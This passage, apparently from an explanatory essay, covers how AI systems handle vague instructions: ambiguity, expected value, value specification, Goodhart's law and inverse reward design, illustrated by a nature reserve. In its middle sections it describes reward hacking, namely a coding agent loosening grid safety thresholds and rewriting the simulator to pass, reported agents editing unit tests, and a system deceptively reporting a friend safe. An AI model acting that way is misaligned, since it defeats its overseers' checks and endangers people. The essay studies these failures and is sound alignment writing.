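# How AI systems should act on vague instructions when they are uncertain what was meant

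## What does it mean for an AI to be uncertain about its goal?

Goal uncertainty is an AI system's uncertainty about what its user wants it to achieve. It arises because people mostly give instructions in ordinary language, which seldom specifies a single course of action. A system that only produces text can leave the ambiguity for its reader to notice, but an agent, which also takes actions such as sending messages or moving money, has to choose a specific action. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to "handle" a request, which could mean paying it, rejecting it or just reporting it. The agent in the example goes ahead and pays overdue tickets. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of whether agents hold back when they should not act, has a similar case with the verb "finalize", which can mean saving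 something or sending it.

In a made-up case with more at stake, a system manages a nature reserve on a budget of 100 units, and the warden tells it to "look after the animals on this reserve." Three readings are plausible, with the probabilities below.

| Reading | Probability | A lame antelope | A herd that has outgrown its grazing | Poachers' snares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep as many alive as possible | 0.5 | Treat it | Bring in feed | Remove them |
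| Keep their suffering low | 0.3 | Relieve the pain, or put it down if it cannot recover | Use fertility control, so that fewer young starve | Remove them |
| Leave them wild | 0.2 | Leave it to the predators | Let hunger thin the herd | Remove them |

The readings imply the same action on the snares but differ on almost everything else. Some of these differences are only about money, since a unit of the budget spent on the vet cannot also be spent on fertility control. Others arise because the measures work against each other. Feed keeps more antelope alive this year, which means more antelope to feed next year and possibly more hunger. It also makes the herd less wild. Dividing the budget evenly would settle the competition for money, but it would not help where two measures undo each other.

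### Ambiguity, vagueness and things left unsaid

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) distinguishes ambiguity, vagueness and underspecification, which everyday talk lumps together. An ambiguous word has more than one distinct meaning, as "bat" does. A vague word lacks a sharp boundary. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, gives the example "Mary has many siblings", where one can count the siblings and still not know whether the sentence is true. An underspecified statement leaves something out, even though its words may be clear. Someone with three sisters who plans to visit "one of my sisters" has used no ambiguous word but has not said which sister.

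Context often supplies what an instruction leaves out. Someone who orders filet mignon expects it cooked from a waiter and raw from a butcher, without having to say so. She and her colleagues base their definition for AI agents on this point. They call a request underspecified when its words and the available context together don't determine what the agent should do, so the same request can be complete in one setting and incomplete in another.

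Papers use "underspecification" and "ambiguity" differently. *LHAW* (2026), which studies long agent tasks, calls a request underspecified only if it lacks something the agent needs to succeed, and ambiguous if it has several complete answers. *AM-Bench* (2026) tests agents on both kinds of request and separately distinguishes problems in the goal, the background information and the constraints. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses "ambiguity" to cover vagueness as well, arguing that the two usually occur together. For example, "harmful" can mean physical, emotional or reputational harm, and even after a reader has settled on emotional harm, it is still unclear exactly what counts.

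The warden's sentence has all of these faults. "Animals" is vague at the edges (does a tick count?). The sentence leaves out how long the job lasts and whether the system may spend the whole budget. Most of the difficulty comes from "look after". The phrase may be ambiguous in the way "harmful" is, with three separate meanings, or it may have what Égré calls multidimensionality, a kind of vagueness found in words like "good" and "intelligent", which leave open what qualities matter and how to weigh them against each other.

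Whether "look after" is ambiguous or multidimensional affects what the system should do. If it is ambiguous, the warden meant one of the three readings, and any time or money the system spends on the other two goes toward something the warden didn't mean. If it is multidimensional, the warden may have meant some blend of survival, comfort and wildness, in which case a compromise is the correct reading. For simplicity, the reserve example treats the instruction as ambiguous, with one intended reading out of three, but real instructions often won't fit that assumption.

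### Objectives, probabilities and expected value

An objective is a definite rule that ranks outcomes and that a system acts to satisfy. In mathematical terms, the rule is a reward function or a utility function, which gives better outcomes higher numbers. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a reward function that scores each state of the world. The scores add up over time, with later ones counting for less, and courses of events with higher totals rank higher.

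An interpretation is one objective that an instruction could have meant. The three readings of the warden's sentence become interpretations once they are made more precise. For example, "Keep their suffering low" does not specify how to weigh one animal's long illness against a hundred brief frights. Writing an objective down exactly is a hard problem of its own. Each interpretation's probability is how likely it is to be the intended one, given the information the system has. The probabilities add up to 1, which assumes that the intended interpretation is on the list.

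The standard way to compare actions under uncertainty is by expected value, which is the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill, a doctor, is treating a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which. If a cure scores 100, partial relief 90 and death −100, drugs B and C each have an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, while drug A has 90. Jill should therefore prescribe A even though she knows it is not the best drug for this patient, which is why "do whatever is most likely to be best" is bad advice.

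Jill knows what she wants and is unsure which drug will deliver it. The same arithmetic works when the system is unsure what to want:

$$EV(a) = \sum_i p_i \, V_i(a)$$

Here $a$ is an action, $p_i$ is the probability that interpretation $i$ is the intended one, and $V_i(a)$ is how good the action is if interpretation $i$ is right. The action's overall score is the sum of its scores under every interpretation, each weighted by the probability of that interpretation. If the action's results are uncertain, $V_i(a)$ is already an average over those results. Marklund and colleagues take both averages in one step, over how the world works and over which reward function is true.

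The formula needs a common scale for comparing outcomes. Jill's case had one, since cures and deaths happen to the same patient and can both be scored on it. It is much less clear how many surviving antelope equal a given amount of wildness, and without an answer the sum has no meaning. Picking the highest expected value is the usual starting point, but other rules are possible.

### Facts, meanings and what is right

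A system can be uncertain about facts, such as whether the river on the reserve will dry up before the rains. It can be uncertain about what the speaker meant, such as whether the warden had survival or low suffering in mind. It can also be uncertain about what is right. Even if the warden has explained that the aim is low suffering, and the system knows that killing the reserve's predators would achieve it, the system may still be uncertain whether it is right to kill them. Philosophers call this last kind normative uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what is right or valuable. They debate whether normative uncertainty about basic principles should affect a person's choices at all.

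The three cases are easy to confuse because the formula looks much the same in each, but they are resolved in quite different ways. Watching the river settles the question about it, and asking the warden may settle what the warden meant. Neither helps with the question about the predators, because that case assumes the AI already knows the facts and what the warden wants.

The warden may also be uncertain about the goal. Marklund and colleagues distinguish empirical uncertainty, which is about facts, from what they call specification uncertainty, which arises when a designer hasn't had time to work out a full statement of their own preferences and so doesn't yet know what it would contain. A warden who has never thought about lame antelope has this second kind of uncertainty. "What the warden meant" is then, at least in part, what the warden would decide after thinking it over. The paper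 assumes that people could in principle write out their preferences given enough time. If they couldn't, there would be no fact that makes some of the probabilities in the formula right or wrong.

### Where the uncertainty is

Some systems are uncertain about their goals in a literal sense, because they are designed to represent probabilities over possible goals. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study assistance games, in which a person knows the goal and a robot helper has to work it out. In their example, the two take turns placing blocks, and the person has one of two shapes in mind. The robot stores a probability for each shape. After each of the person's moves, it updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, and then places the block with the highest expected value. An engineer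 could read the probabilities directly from the program. *AssistanceZero* (2025) works with roughly 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals, too many for any computer to store one by one, so the program has to represent the probabilities in a compressed form.

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has no such component. Its developers train a large network to produce text and don't write a list of objectives into it. Saying that a language model "gives 0.5 to survival" therefore means that it behaves roughly as if it stored that number.

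Researchers disagree about how useful it is to describe AI systems as having goals. One common definition is that a system has a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it pursues that goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that the same behaviour can fit different goals. A mouse that runs through a maze to a piece of cheese might be after that cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. They conclude that a measurement of this kind only shows how well a formal model fits the system. *Utility Engineering* (2025) takes the opposing view that coherent value systems emerge in language models during training.

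In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven language models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as different numbers of lives saved in different countries, and fitted a utility function to each model's choices to rank the outcomes. These functions predicted about 94% of the choices that had not been used in the fitting. The researchers then asked the models for essays, translations and other writing, and promised that a winning entry would bring about an outcome the model had ranked high, or one it had ranked low. Blind judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. When the researchers simply urged the models to do well, the judges preferred the resulting work 76.8% of the time, so the tasks did leave room for improvement. The utility functions predicted the models' choices very well but not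 the quality of their work, which is about what one would expect if a utility function describes a model's choices but is not part of the mechanism that produces its behaviour.

Studies of models' internal activity have found signals of ambiguity, but not a list of objectives. Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, compared a model's internal activity on ambiguous sentences with its activity on clarified versions. Adding the average difference to the model's activity as it ran made it somewhat more likely to call a sentence ambiguous. *FinInteract* (2026) reports that internal activity in four open models reveals whether a financial question is ambiguous, and in the two larger models also how it is ambiguous, but that this doesn't show that the models use the information. A signal that a sentence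 has several readings doesn't identify those readings or how likely each one is. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combine behavioural tests with this kind of inspection and say that no established method exists for attributing goals to such systems.

A language model can also write out the list. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained models to respond to an ambiguous request with several interpretations and an answer to each. A developer could store such a list, assign each interpretation a probability, and have a program choose actions using the formula above. The combined system would then be uncertain in the literal sense, whatever happens inside the model.

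A system that is uncertain between three objectives might give them weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. In any single choice between spending plans, it will pick the same plan as a system with one fixed objective that blends the three in those proportions. The two systems differ only in how they handle new information. If the warden remarks that the sight of an animal in pain is unbearable, the uncertain system shifts its weights towards low suffering, while the fixed system carries on as before. The fixed system also has no reason to ask the warden what the instruction meant. So we can check whether even a language model is uncertain about its goal by testing whether its behaviour responds to evidence about what the person wanted.

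### What the system can do

The AI can guess. On the reserve, it might spend all 100 units on survival because that is the most likely reading. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which studies research agents that receive incomplete questions, separates agents that state an assumption and then proceed from those that show no sign of having noticed a gap. If the AI states its assumption, the warden can at least object to it. *AgentAbstain* uses "safety-by-luck" for a model that misses the second meaning and happens to choose the less risky one.

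The system can hedge by choosing an action that partly serves several interpretations instead of fully serving one. Jill's drug A is a kind of hedge between two possibilities about the drugs. The system could divide its budget among the three readings, or put a large share into removing snares. Hedging is not necessarily safe. Feed and fertility control may work against each other, and there is an argument that in extreme cases hedging could create an s-risk, a risk of severe suffering on a scale far beyond all suffering on Earth so far.

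The AI can ask the warden what the instruction meant before it acts, which is called clarification. This takes up the warden's time, and the herd goes hungry until the warden answers.

Or it can hold back, spending little and taking no step it cannot reverse. On the reserve, this favors one reading, though it looks neutral. Apart from the snares, "leave them wild" more or less means doing nothing, so a system that holds back has in effect acted on the least probable reading.

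## Why can't the intended objective simply be written down?

The warden could try to avoid ambiguity by giving the system an exact objective. This task, which researchers call value specification, means stating an objective so precisely that a system pursuing it does what people want. It is difficult because people leave out whatever they take for granted, and a capable system may reach the stated goal in a way nobody thought to rule out.

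Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes an imaginary device that brings about any outcome its user can describe, within the laws of physics. The user's mother is in a burning building. The device doesn't accept requests in English, so the user selects her from a photo and asks for the greatest possible distance between her and the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. The device has a button for users who regret a wish, but a burning beam falls on the user before they can press it, because the device also avoids futures in which anyone presses the button.

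In Yudkowsky's example, a user whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be far away from it, and the wish is granted by an explosion that kills her and throws her body clear. The user wanted her alive, unburned and not traumatised, and would have sacrificed the family dog to save her, but not another person. Nobody lists these conditions when calling for help, because no human rescuer would consider blowing up the building. Yudkowsky concludes that a safe wish would have to contain an entire human morality.

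The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this kind of failure perverse instantiation. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make people smile and that does so by manipulating their facial muscles directly. Modest goals don't avoid the problem, because an AI that only has to make ten paperclips can always use more resources to become surer that there are ten.

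### What happens to the things an objective leaves out

These stories have a common mechanism. Russell (2014) points out in *Of myths and moonshine* that when an objective depends on only some of the variables in a situation, a system that optimises it will often push the others to extreme values. Suppose the reserve's objective counts live animals and nothing else, so that their size is one of the variables left out. An antelope adds no more to the count than a beetle but eats much more, so the highest count might come from clearing out the antelope and breeding beetles.

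In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) compares specifying an objective to linear programming, where the best solution always lies at a corner or along an edge of the set of possible solutions. He applies the idea to a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to train a simple program to recognise happy faces and voices, then build an AI to produce as much of that happiness as possible. The AI would score highest by making vast numbers of tiny machines that mimic happy people. Hibbard's objective left out size and moral worth, which are easy to overlook because nearly everything that has ever looked happy was a human-sized person. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw.

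Soares argues that each patch to an objective closes one route and leaves the system searching for the nearest open one. In Yudkowsky's story, the user forbids explosions, and the mother falls from a second-storey window instead. Soares also describes a real case from 2002, in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that oscillates. The algorithm would have produced an ordinary oscillator on a simplified model of a circuit board, but on real hardware it turned the board's tracks into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. Nobody had thought to exclude radio signals, because the simplified model didn't include them.

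Examples like these show that some objectives fail, but a careful enough designer might still be able to write one that doesn't. To judge whether that is possible, we need to know roughly how much the designer would have to write.

### How much a designer would have to say

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, March 2026) proves a lower bound on this amount. In the paper's model, a true reward function $r^*$ represents the designer's real preferences by giving every outcome a score between −1 and 1. The designer cannot write this function out in full, so they send the agent a message of $k$ bits, which could be code, written principles or a large number of human choices between pairs of outcomes. The agent builds a proxy reward function $\hat r$ from the message. It then learns exactly how the world works and picks the policy, or complete plan of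 action, with the highest expected proxy reward.

The mutual information $I(r^*;\hat r)$ measures how many bits the proxy reward $\hat r$ carries about the true reward $r^*$. A $k$-bit message from the designer cannot convey more than $k$ bits of information, so $k \ge I(r^*;\hat r)$. If a safe proxy must have high mutual information with the true reward, the designer has to supply at least that many bits.

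The paper defines "safe" using two reference points. The contemporary value $V_0$ is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen with no information about the world or the designer's preferences. A robot running an untrained neural network has roughly this value because it falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The primordial value $\bar V$ is the best expected true reward when a fully capable agent maximises a reward function unrelated to the designer's preferences. Such an agent would rearrange the world into whatever scored highest on that function. The paper considers situations where $\bar V$ is close to zero and $V_0$ is far above it, and it counts performance below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between the two as catastrophic.

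The main theorem gives a condition that any agent performing at or above the threshold must meet:

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \ge \frac{1}{p_{\max}} \; d_{KL}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\big)$$

Here $p_{\max}$ is the highest attainability of any outcome, where attainability is the chance that a capable agent could bring the outcome about, averaged over the ways the world might be. The term $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward under an unrelated objective. The last factor is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities $p$ and $q$ are and equals $p\log_2(p/q) + (1-p)\log_2((1-p)/(1-q))$ bits.

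The theorem rests on three main assumptions. The first is that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, so learning the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another. The second is that the true reward is independent of what is attainable. The third is that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about the world.

A simplified case from the paper shows where the formula comes from. Every outcome is either safe or unsafe, and only one in $L$ will turn out to be attainable. Imagine sorting the outcomes at random into $L$ groups, one of which will be the attainable group. The agent will choose the outcome with the highest proxy reward in that group. The designer doesn't know which group it will be, so the proxy needs a safe outcome at the top of most of them, even though only one will ever matter. If one outcome in a hundred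 is safe and the designer wants a safe result at least half the time, the cost is

$$0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.01} + 0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.99} \approx 2.3 \text{ bits}$$

per group, and at least $2.3L$ bits in total.

Whether that is a lot depends on $L$. If $L$ is a million, the total is about 290 kilobytes, less than a typical phone photo. But an outcome in this model is an entire future history, and particular histories are extremely hard to bring about. Suppose rain on the reserve is as unpredictable as a coin toss on each of the next 100 days. The chance of bringing about any one exact history is then at most one in $2^{100}$, so the designer would have to supply about $3 \times 10^{30}$ bits, more than all the world's computers can store.

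The rain example also shows the theorem's weakest assumption, which is that the values of different histories are unrelated. Two histories that differ only in which Tuesday was wet are worth about the same to the warden. A second theorem in the paper allows some generalisation by sorting outcomes into cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same value, and the values of different cells are independent. The formula then uses the attainability of a whole cell. If all the rain patterns go into one cell, the weather adds nothing to the designer's task.

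Marklund and colleagues argue that generalisation would not help much in practice, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. The rain example is different, because only one pattern will occur. They also estimate that describing a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that a sufficient contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the formula gives only the number of bits needed to pick out *some* safe outcome, which can be far fewer than the number needed to describe one completely. How much would actually have to be written down depends on how many importantly different kinds of future there are and how rare the safe ones are, and nobody has measured either.

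The second assumption is doubtful too. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund and colleagues observe that people want oxygen and live on a planet that has it, because they evolved there. So what people value is not independent of what the world offers.

The theorem is more convincing as an account of what goes wrong than as an estimate of how many bits a real designer needs. In the paper's example, a utility company has a coding agent maintain the software that runs an energy grid, with an objective based on the number of outages and on passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, then changes the simulator so that the software still passes. Causing this harm takes skill, since an agent that changed the code at random would be unlikely to get a single change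 accepted. The company could forbid any trick it knew about, but it would have to know about all of them in advance.

The theorem covers any fixed objective that scores outcomes, including one learned from human feedback. A blend of the warden's three readings in fixed proportions is also a fixed objective, so the theorem covers it too. It does not cover systems that imitate human actions, because their training scores the actions themselves. The paper leaves open whether its conclusions hold for a system that has finished training and no longer explicitly maximises anything.

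### Why a weaker agent can do better

A poor objective can still be useful if the agent doesn't pursue it too hard. To show this, the March paper starts with an agent that picks at random among the best uninformed policies, then makes it favour those with a high proxy reward. The probability of each starting policy becomes proportional to $e^{\lambda \hat f(\pi)}$, where $\hat f(\pi)$ is the policy's expected proxy reward and $\lambda$, the optimisation pressure, sets how strongly the agent favours a high proxy reward. At $\lambda = 0$ the proxy has no effect and the agent achieves the contemporary value.

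The paper proves a theorem, "Goldilocks' Law", that for any positive number of bits, however small, there is a proxy carrying at most that much information with which the agent beats the contemporary value at some positive $\lambda$. The only substantial condition is that some of the starting policies can turn out better than others. The proof uses a proxy that adds random noise to a faint copy of the true reward. The noise raises the scores of bad policies as often as those of good ones, so leaning slightly towards high scores helps on average. Strong optimisation can instead lead the agent to whichever outcome the noise happens to raise most. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once someone optimises it strongly.

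Developers already do something similar when they keep a language model close to its original version during later training, or stop the training early. But the theorem proves only that a good proxy and a good setting exist. It doesn't show how to find the setting for the objective a designer actually has, and the gain could be tiny. The errors in real objectives also aren't random. The warden who forgets to mention wildness makes the same error about every plan, so even mild optimization may make the outcome worse.

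### Measuring how bad a wrong objective is

Marklund and colleagues propose a simpler way to measure the damage in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. The baseline value $V^{\emptyset}$ is the expected value of the future if nobody deploys the agent. Performance below the baseline is harmful, but the harm may be as minor as a robot knocking over a vase, so the definition needs a second point for scale. This is the orthogonal value $V^{\perp}$, the expected value of a course of events unconnected to the designer's preferences. Formally, the course of events comes from the probability distribution with the shortest computer program, and it is independent of the true reward. For the reserve, the baseline includes decades of fencing, waterholes and patrols. The orthogonal value is roughly that of the same land with everything on it shuffled at random.

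Performance $V$ is catastrophic to degree $\eta$, a number from 0 to 1, if

$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta)V^{\emptyset}$$

In the paper's worked example, the state of the world is a position on a 48-by-48 grid with one good spot and one bad spot. People have moved the position close to the good spot and keep moving it closer. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the good starting position and 3.7 from the expected progress. The orthogonal value is 0, because a position unrelated to people's preferences is as likely to be near the bad spot as the good one. An agent that achieves 3.9 is catastrophic to degree 0.5, because it has undone half the benefit.

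Both reference values are averages over the designer's uncertainty about which reward function describes their preferences. The paper evaluates an agent the same way, by its average performance across all the possible reward functions.

The paper also uses the computer game Minecraft to show that the orthogonal value is a disaster but not the worst possible result. A random arrangement of blocks almost never contains the city a player wants to build, or one the player would detest, such as a city in which every building looks like a giant spider. The scale doesn't distinguish the random arrangement from the detested city, because everything at or below the orthogonal value is catastrophic to degree 1. That is a serious omission for anyone worried about severe suffering, which could be far worse than a random outcome.

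### Is nearly right good enough?

Both papers compare the designer's preferences with unrelated objectives. A careful designer would at least write down something close to the intended objective, so we also need to know how much getting close helps. Soares relies on Yudkowsky's fragility of value thesis, which holds that a failure along a single dimension, such as too little respect for freedom, could destroy nearly all the value of an outcome. Soares does not defend the thesis in the paper, and there are several reasons to doubt that it holds in general.

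How much a slight error in the written objective matters depends on how hard the system optimises. Two wardens who weigh animal suffering slightly differently would run a wildlife reserve in much the same way, and might disagree about a few lame antelope a year. Their difference would matter far more if each could redesign every animal from scratch. A system with a slightly wrong objective might try to be honest but have a somewhat odd idea of what counts as a lie. In ordinary situations it would behave almost exactly like the intended system. The standard example of a system that fills the universe with paperclips is misleading here, because paperclips aren't a slightly wrong version of what people want.

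Fragility also depends on which values are involved. A system that wants at least one paperclip can leave almost everything else to people, while one that wants as many as possible cannot. A system that gives even a little weight to people getting what they want might leave them plenty of room to pursue it, whatever else it cares about. Someone whose main concern is to avoid suffering would have little objection to a universe of paperclips, because it would contain no suffering. These doubts about fragility are weaker for a system that optimises without limit, but it is unclear whether a very capable system must do so.

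### Pointing to what the speaker would want

A short description can pick out something complicated. "The tallest person in Nairobi" identifies someone without saying anything else about them. Indirect specification applies the same idea to values by defining the objective as whatever the warden would want on reflection, rather than listing what the warden cares about. Yudkowsky's version is the wish "do what I should wish for", which he considers safe only with a genie that shares all of the user's standards of judgement.

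Soares describes two kinds of system for working out what an operator wants. A "do what I mean" system builds a model of its operator, infers the operator's preferences from it and rates outcomes by those preferences. That may be enough for a concrete task, such as curing cancer and then waiting for instructions, but not when the operators don't know what they want. For those cases, Soares considers a system that predicts what the operator would decide after learning everything the system knows, or after hearing many moral arguments. If a warden has never thought about lame antelope and has no settled view on them, the second system could try to predict the view the warden would reach.

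This approach avoids the assumptions of the March theorem. In that model, the agent learns everything it knows about the designer's preferences from the first message, and knowing the value of one outcome gives it no information about the value of another. An agent with an indirect objective looks for more information in the warden's choices, words and reactions. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent could keep learning what its designer wants while it operates, but they leave the analysis of such agents to later work.

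It is hard to write a description that picks out the intended objective. Soares imagines an operator with a friend who has to go into hiding. The system could take the friend to safety. It could also abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, spend the money this saves on the operator and report that the friend is safe. If the system ranks plans by what the operator sees, the second plan ranks higher. A system could also raise its score by making the operator's preferences easier to satisfy. Forbidding it to influence the operator won't work, because even asking what the operator meant has some influence.

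Predicting the results of reflection is harder still. A powerful search for arguments that would change the warden's mind may find some that are persuasive but wrong. Asking the warden to check them doesn't help, since they would persuade the warden. Soares also notes that people's preferences are often contradictory, so reflection might lead to different conclusions depending on which argument came first. In that case, even the warden's "true" wishes would have several interpretations.

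### Don't language models already understand what people mean?

Modern language models have learned from more text about what people want than any designer could write. If one of them can tell what the warden meant, the specification problem might seem to be solved.

The traditional reply is that understanding a wish is different from wanting to fulfill it. Soares writes that people know natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but use contraceptives anyway. The reading-group guide gives a similar answer from Bostrom, in which the AI that makes people smile knows what its makers meant, but its goal is the smiles. In a note added in 2024, Yudkowsky says that his essay on wishes was about what an AI would have to value, and was not a prediction that AI would fail to understand people.

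Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, objects that the older writers had described two problems: producing a function that ranks outcomes about as well as a person would, and getting an AI to care about that function. He argues that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, went a long way towards solving the first, because anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good and get a sensible answer in plain text. He doesn't claim that it solved the second. A year later he put the point more simply, saying that language models usually do what the user meant and don't carry a literal reading to extremes. In the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel, a researcher, makes a similar point. He asks why human preferences should be out of reach when machine learning already produces systems that recognise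 faces and fly helicopters, which nobody can specify precisely either.

Barnett seems right about ordinary requests. If someone asks a chatbot how to get their mother out of a burning building, it won't suggest blowing up the gas main. The argument is weaker when a developer uses the model's judgement as a target for a second, more powerful system. A function can agree with people about every outcome they have considered and still give its highest score to one nobody has imagined, and a strong optimiser will pursue that outcome. Barnett thinks it unreasonable to demand better than human-level judgement. That standard may be enough for a system that gives advice or follows instructions, but too low for one that searches all possible futures for the highest score.

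Recent evidence is mixed. The models that Saparina and Lapata trained to list interpretations show that developers can draw out some of this understanding and use it. But Marklund and colleagues cite 2026 reports of coding agents that modified unit tests, the small checks programmers use to see whether code works, to improve their benchmark scores. A model able to write the code could very likely tell that a programmer who asks for code that passes the tests wants code that works, so this looks like the gap between knowing and caring that the older writers described.

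The experiment by Zhou and Ackerman (2026) counts against a simple version of either view. Their models ranked outcomes consistently but worked no harder when doing well would bring about an outcome they ranked highly. Evidently, being able to say which outcomes are better doesn't guarantee any effort to bring them about. The models were also unlike the device in the burning-building story, which would have done anything to raise its score.

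## How can an AI work out what was probably meant?

An AI system can treat an instruction as evidence about what the speaker wants. It lists the possible interpretations, estimates how likely a person who meant each one would be to say those words, and sets its probabilities accordingly. It can then adjust them as it learns more. Bayes' rule gives the size of each adjustment:

$$P(i \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid i)\,P(i)}{\sum_j P(e \mid j)\,P(j)}$$

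Here $i$ is an interpretation and $e$ is a piece of evidence. The prior $P(i)$ is the probability of the interpretation before considering the evidence, and $P(i \mid e)$ is its probability afterwards. The likelihood $P(e \mid i)$ is the probability of the evidence if the person meant $i$. The sum in the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the system on the reserve starts out treating its three readings as equally likely. The warden then says "look after the animals on this reserve." A warden who wanted the animals left wild would be less likely to put it that way. Suppose a warden who wants survival is 2.5 times as likely to say this as one who wants wildness, and a warden who wants low suffering is 1.5 times as likely as one who wants wildness. The rule then gives probabilities of 0.5 for survival, 0.3 for low suffering and 0.2 for wildness.

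The system then learns that the reserve's owner, who sets the warden's priorities, has just hired a vet. A vet can treat animals and put them down painlessly, so an owner who wanted to keep suffering low would have the most use for one. An owner who wanted the animals left wild would have little use for a vet. The likelihoods below are rough guesses based on this reasoning.

| Reading | Before | Chance of hiring a vet | Product | After |
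|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep as many alive as possible | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Keep their suffering low | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Leave them wild | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The products add up to 0.60, and dividing each one by that total gives the last column. The probability of "leave them wild" is now close to zero, and low suffering and survival are nearly equally probable. An owner who wanted survival would probably hire a vet, but the news leaves that reading's probability unchanged because its likelihood of 0.6 equals the weighted average across the three readings.

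If the law required every reserve to have a vet, all three likelihoods would be 1 and the system would learn nothing from the hiring. Most of the difficulty is in estimating these likelihoods, because they depend on how people with different goals talk and act, which varies from person to person. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) tested language models on a building task with incomplete instructions. When the speaker relied on context to fill the gaps, GPT filled them as expected in 98% of cases, Claude in 92.4% and Gemini in 88.8%. This approach often failed with a literal-minded speaker, but the models, like some people, kept leaning towards the reading that context suggested, and their choices became more erratic.

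### A written objective as evidence

The same reasoning works when a person has written down an exact objective. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward function a designer writes as evidence about the one the designer intended. In the paper's example, an engineer programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her test area has no lava, so she never thinks to penalise it. A robot that takes her reward function literally may later drive into lava.

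Their main assumption is that designers tend to write reward functions that produce good behaviour, by the designer's true standards, in the environment they have in mind:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\Big(\beta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \;\big|\; \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)\big]\Big)$$

The features $\phi(\xi)$ describe a route $\xi$, for example by how many squares of grass it crosses. Weights specify how much each feature is worth. Alice wrote the weights $\tilde w$ and intended the weights $w^*$, and $\tilde M$ is the environment she tested in. The expectation measures how well the robot would score by her intended weights if it pursued the written ones in that environment. The number $\beta$ sets how good a designer the robot assumes Alice is.

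None of the routes in Alice's tests crosses lava, so the intended weight on lava has no effect on this likelihood. A designer who hates lava and one who doesn't mind it would be equally likely to write the same reward function. The robot therefore learns that Alice dislikes grass and remains as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

A warden might likewise write a rule that counts live antelope and test it in wet years. While grass is plentiful, counting only well-fed antelope would lead to much the same decisions. In a drought the decisions would differ, and the system shouldn't take the warden's silence about hunger to mean that hunger doesn't matter.

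The exact calculation needs too much computing power, because it involves working out how the robot would behave under every reward function Alice could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it by sampling some of those functions. They also use a shortcut in which the robot treats the training behaviour as if Alice had demonstrated it $\beta$ times, then applies inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring a reward function from behaviour.

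They tested the approach on grid maps called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They measured how often the robot entered lava, compared with a robot that took the written reward literally. There were four versions of the task:

- In the simplest, the robot could recognise lava but had no reliable information about what it was worth.
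- In another, the robot had two sensors that agreed during training. In the test, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other.
- The last two had no label for lava at all. Each type of ground produced a reading of 50 numbers, and the designer based the reward either on those raw readings or on a classifier that knew only dirt, grass and the target.

The robot using inverse reward design reliably avoided lava in the first two versions. In the second, it went to a target on which both sensors agreed. It did nearly as well with raw readings. Every method did worse with the classifier, which sometimes labelled a lava square as the target. These experiments used simulated designers, whose errors were simpler than the systematic oversights real people make.

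### The planner that avoids the lava

Uncertainty about lava doesn't by itself keep the robot out of it. If the robot simply averaged over the possible weights, it would act as if lava had the average weight, which might be harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of weights $\{w_i\}$ from the robot's probabilities and choose the route with the best worst case:

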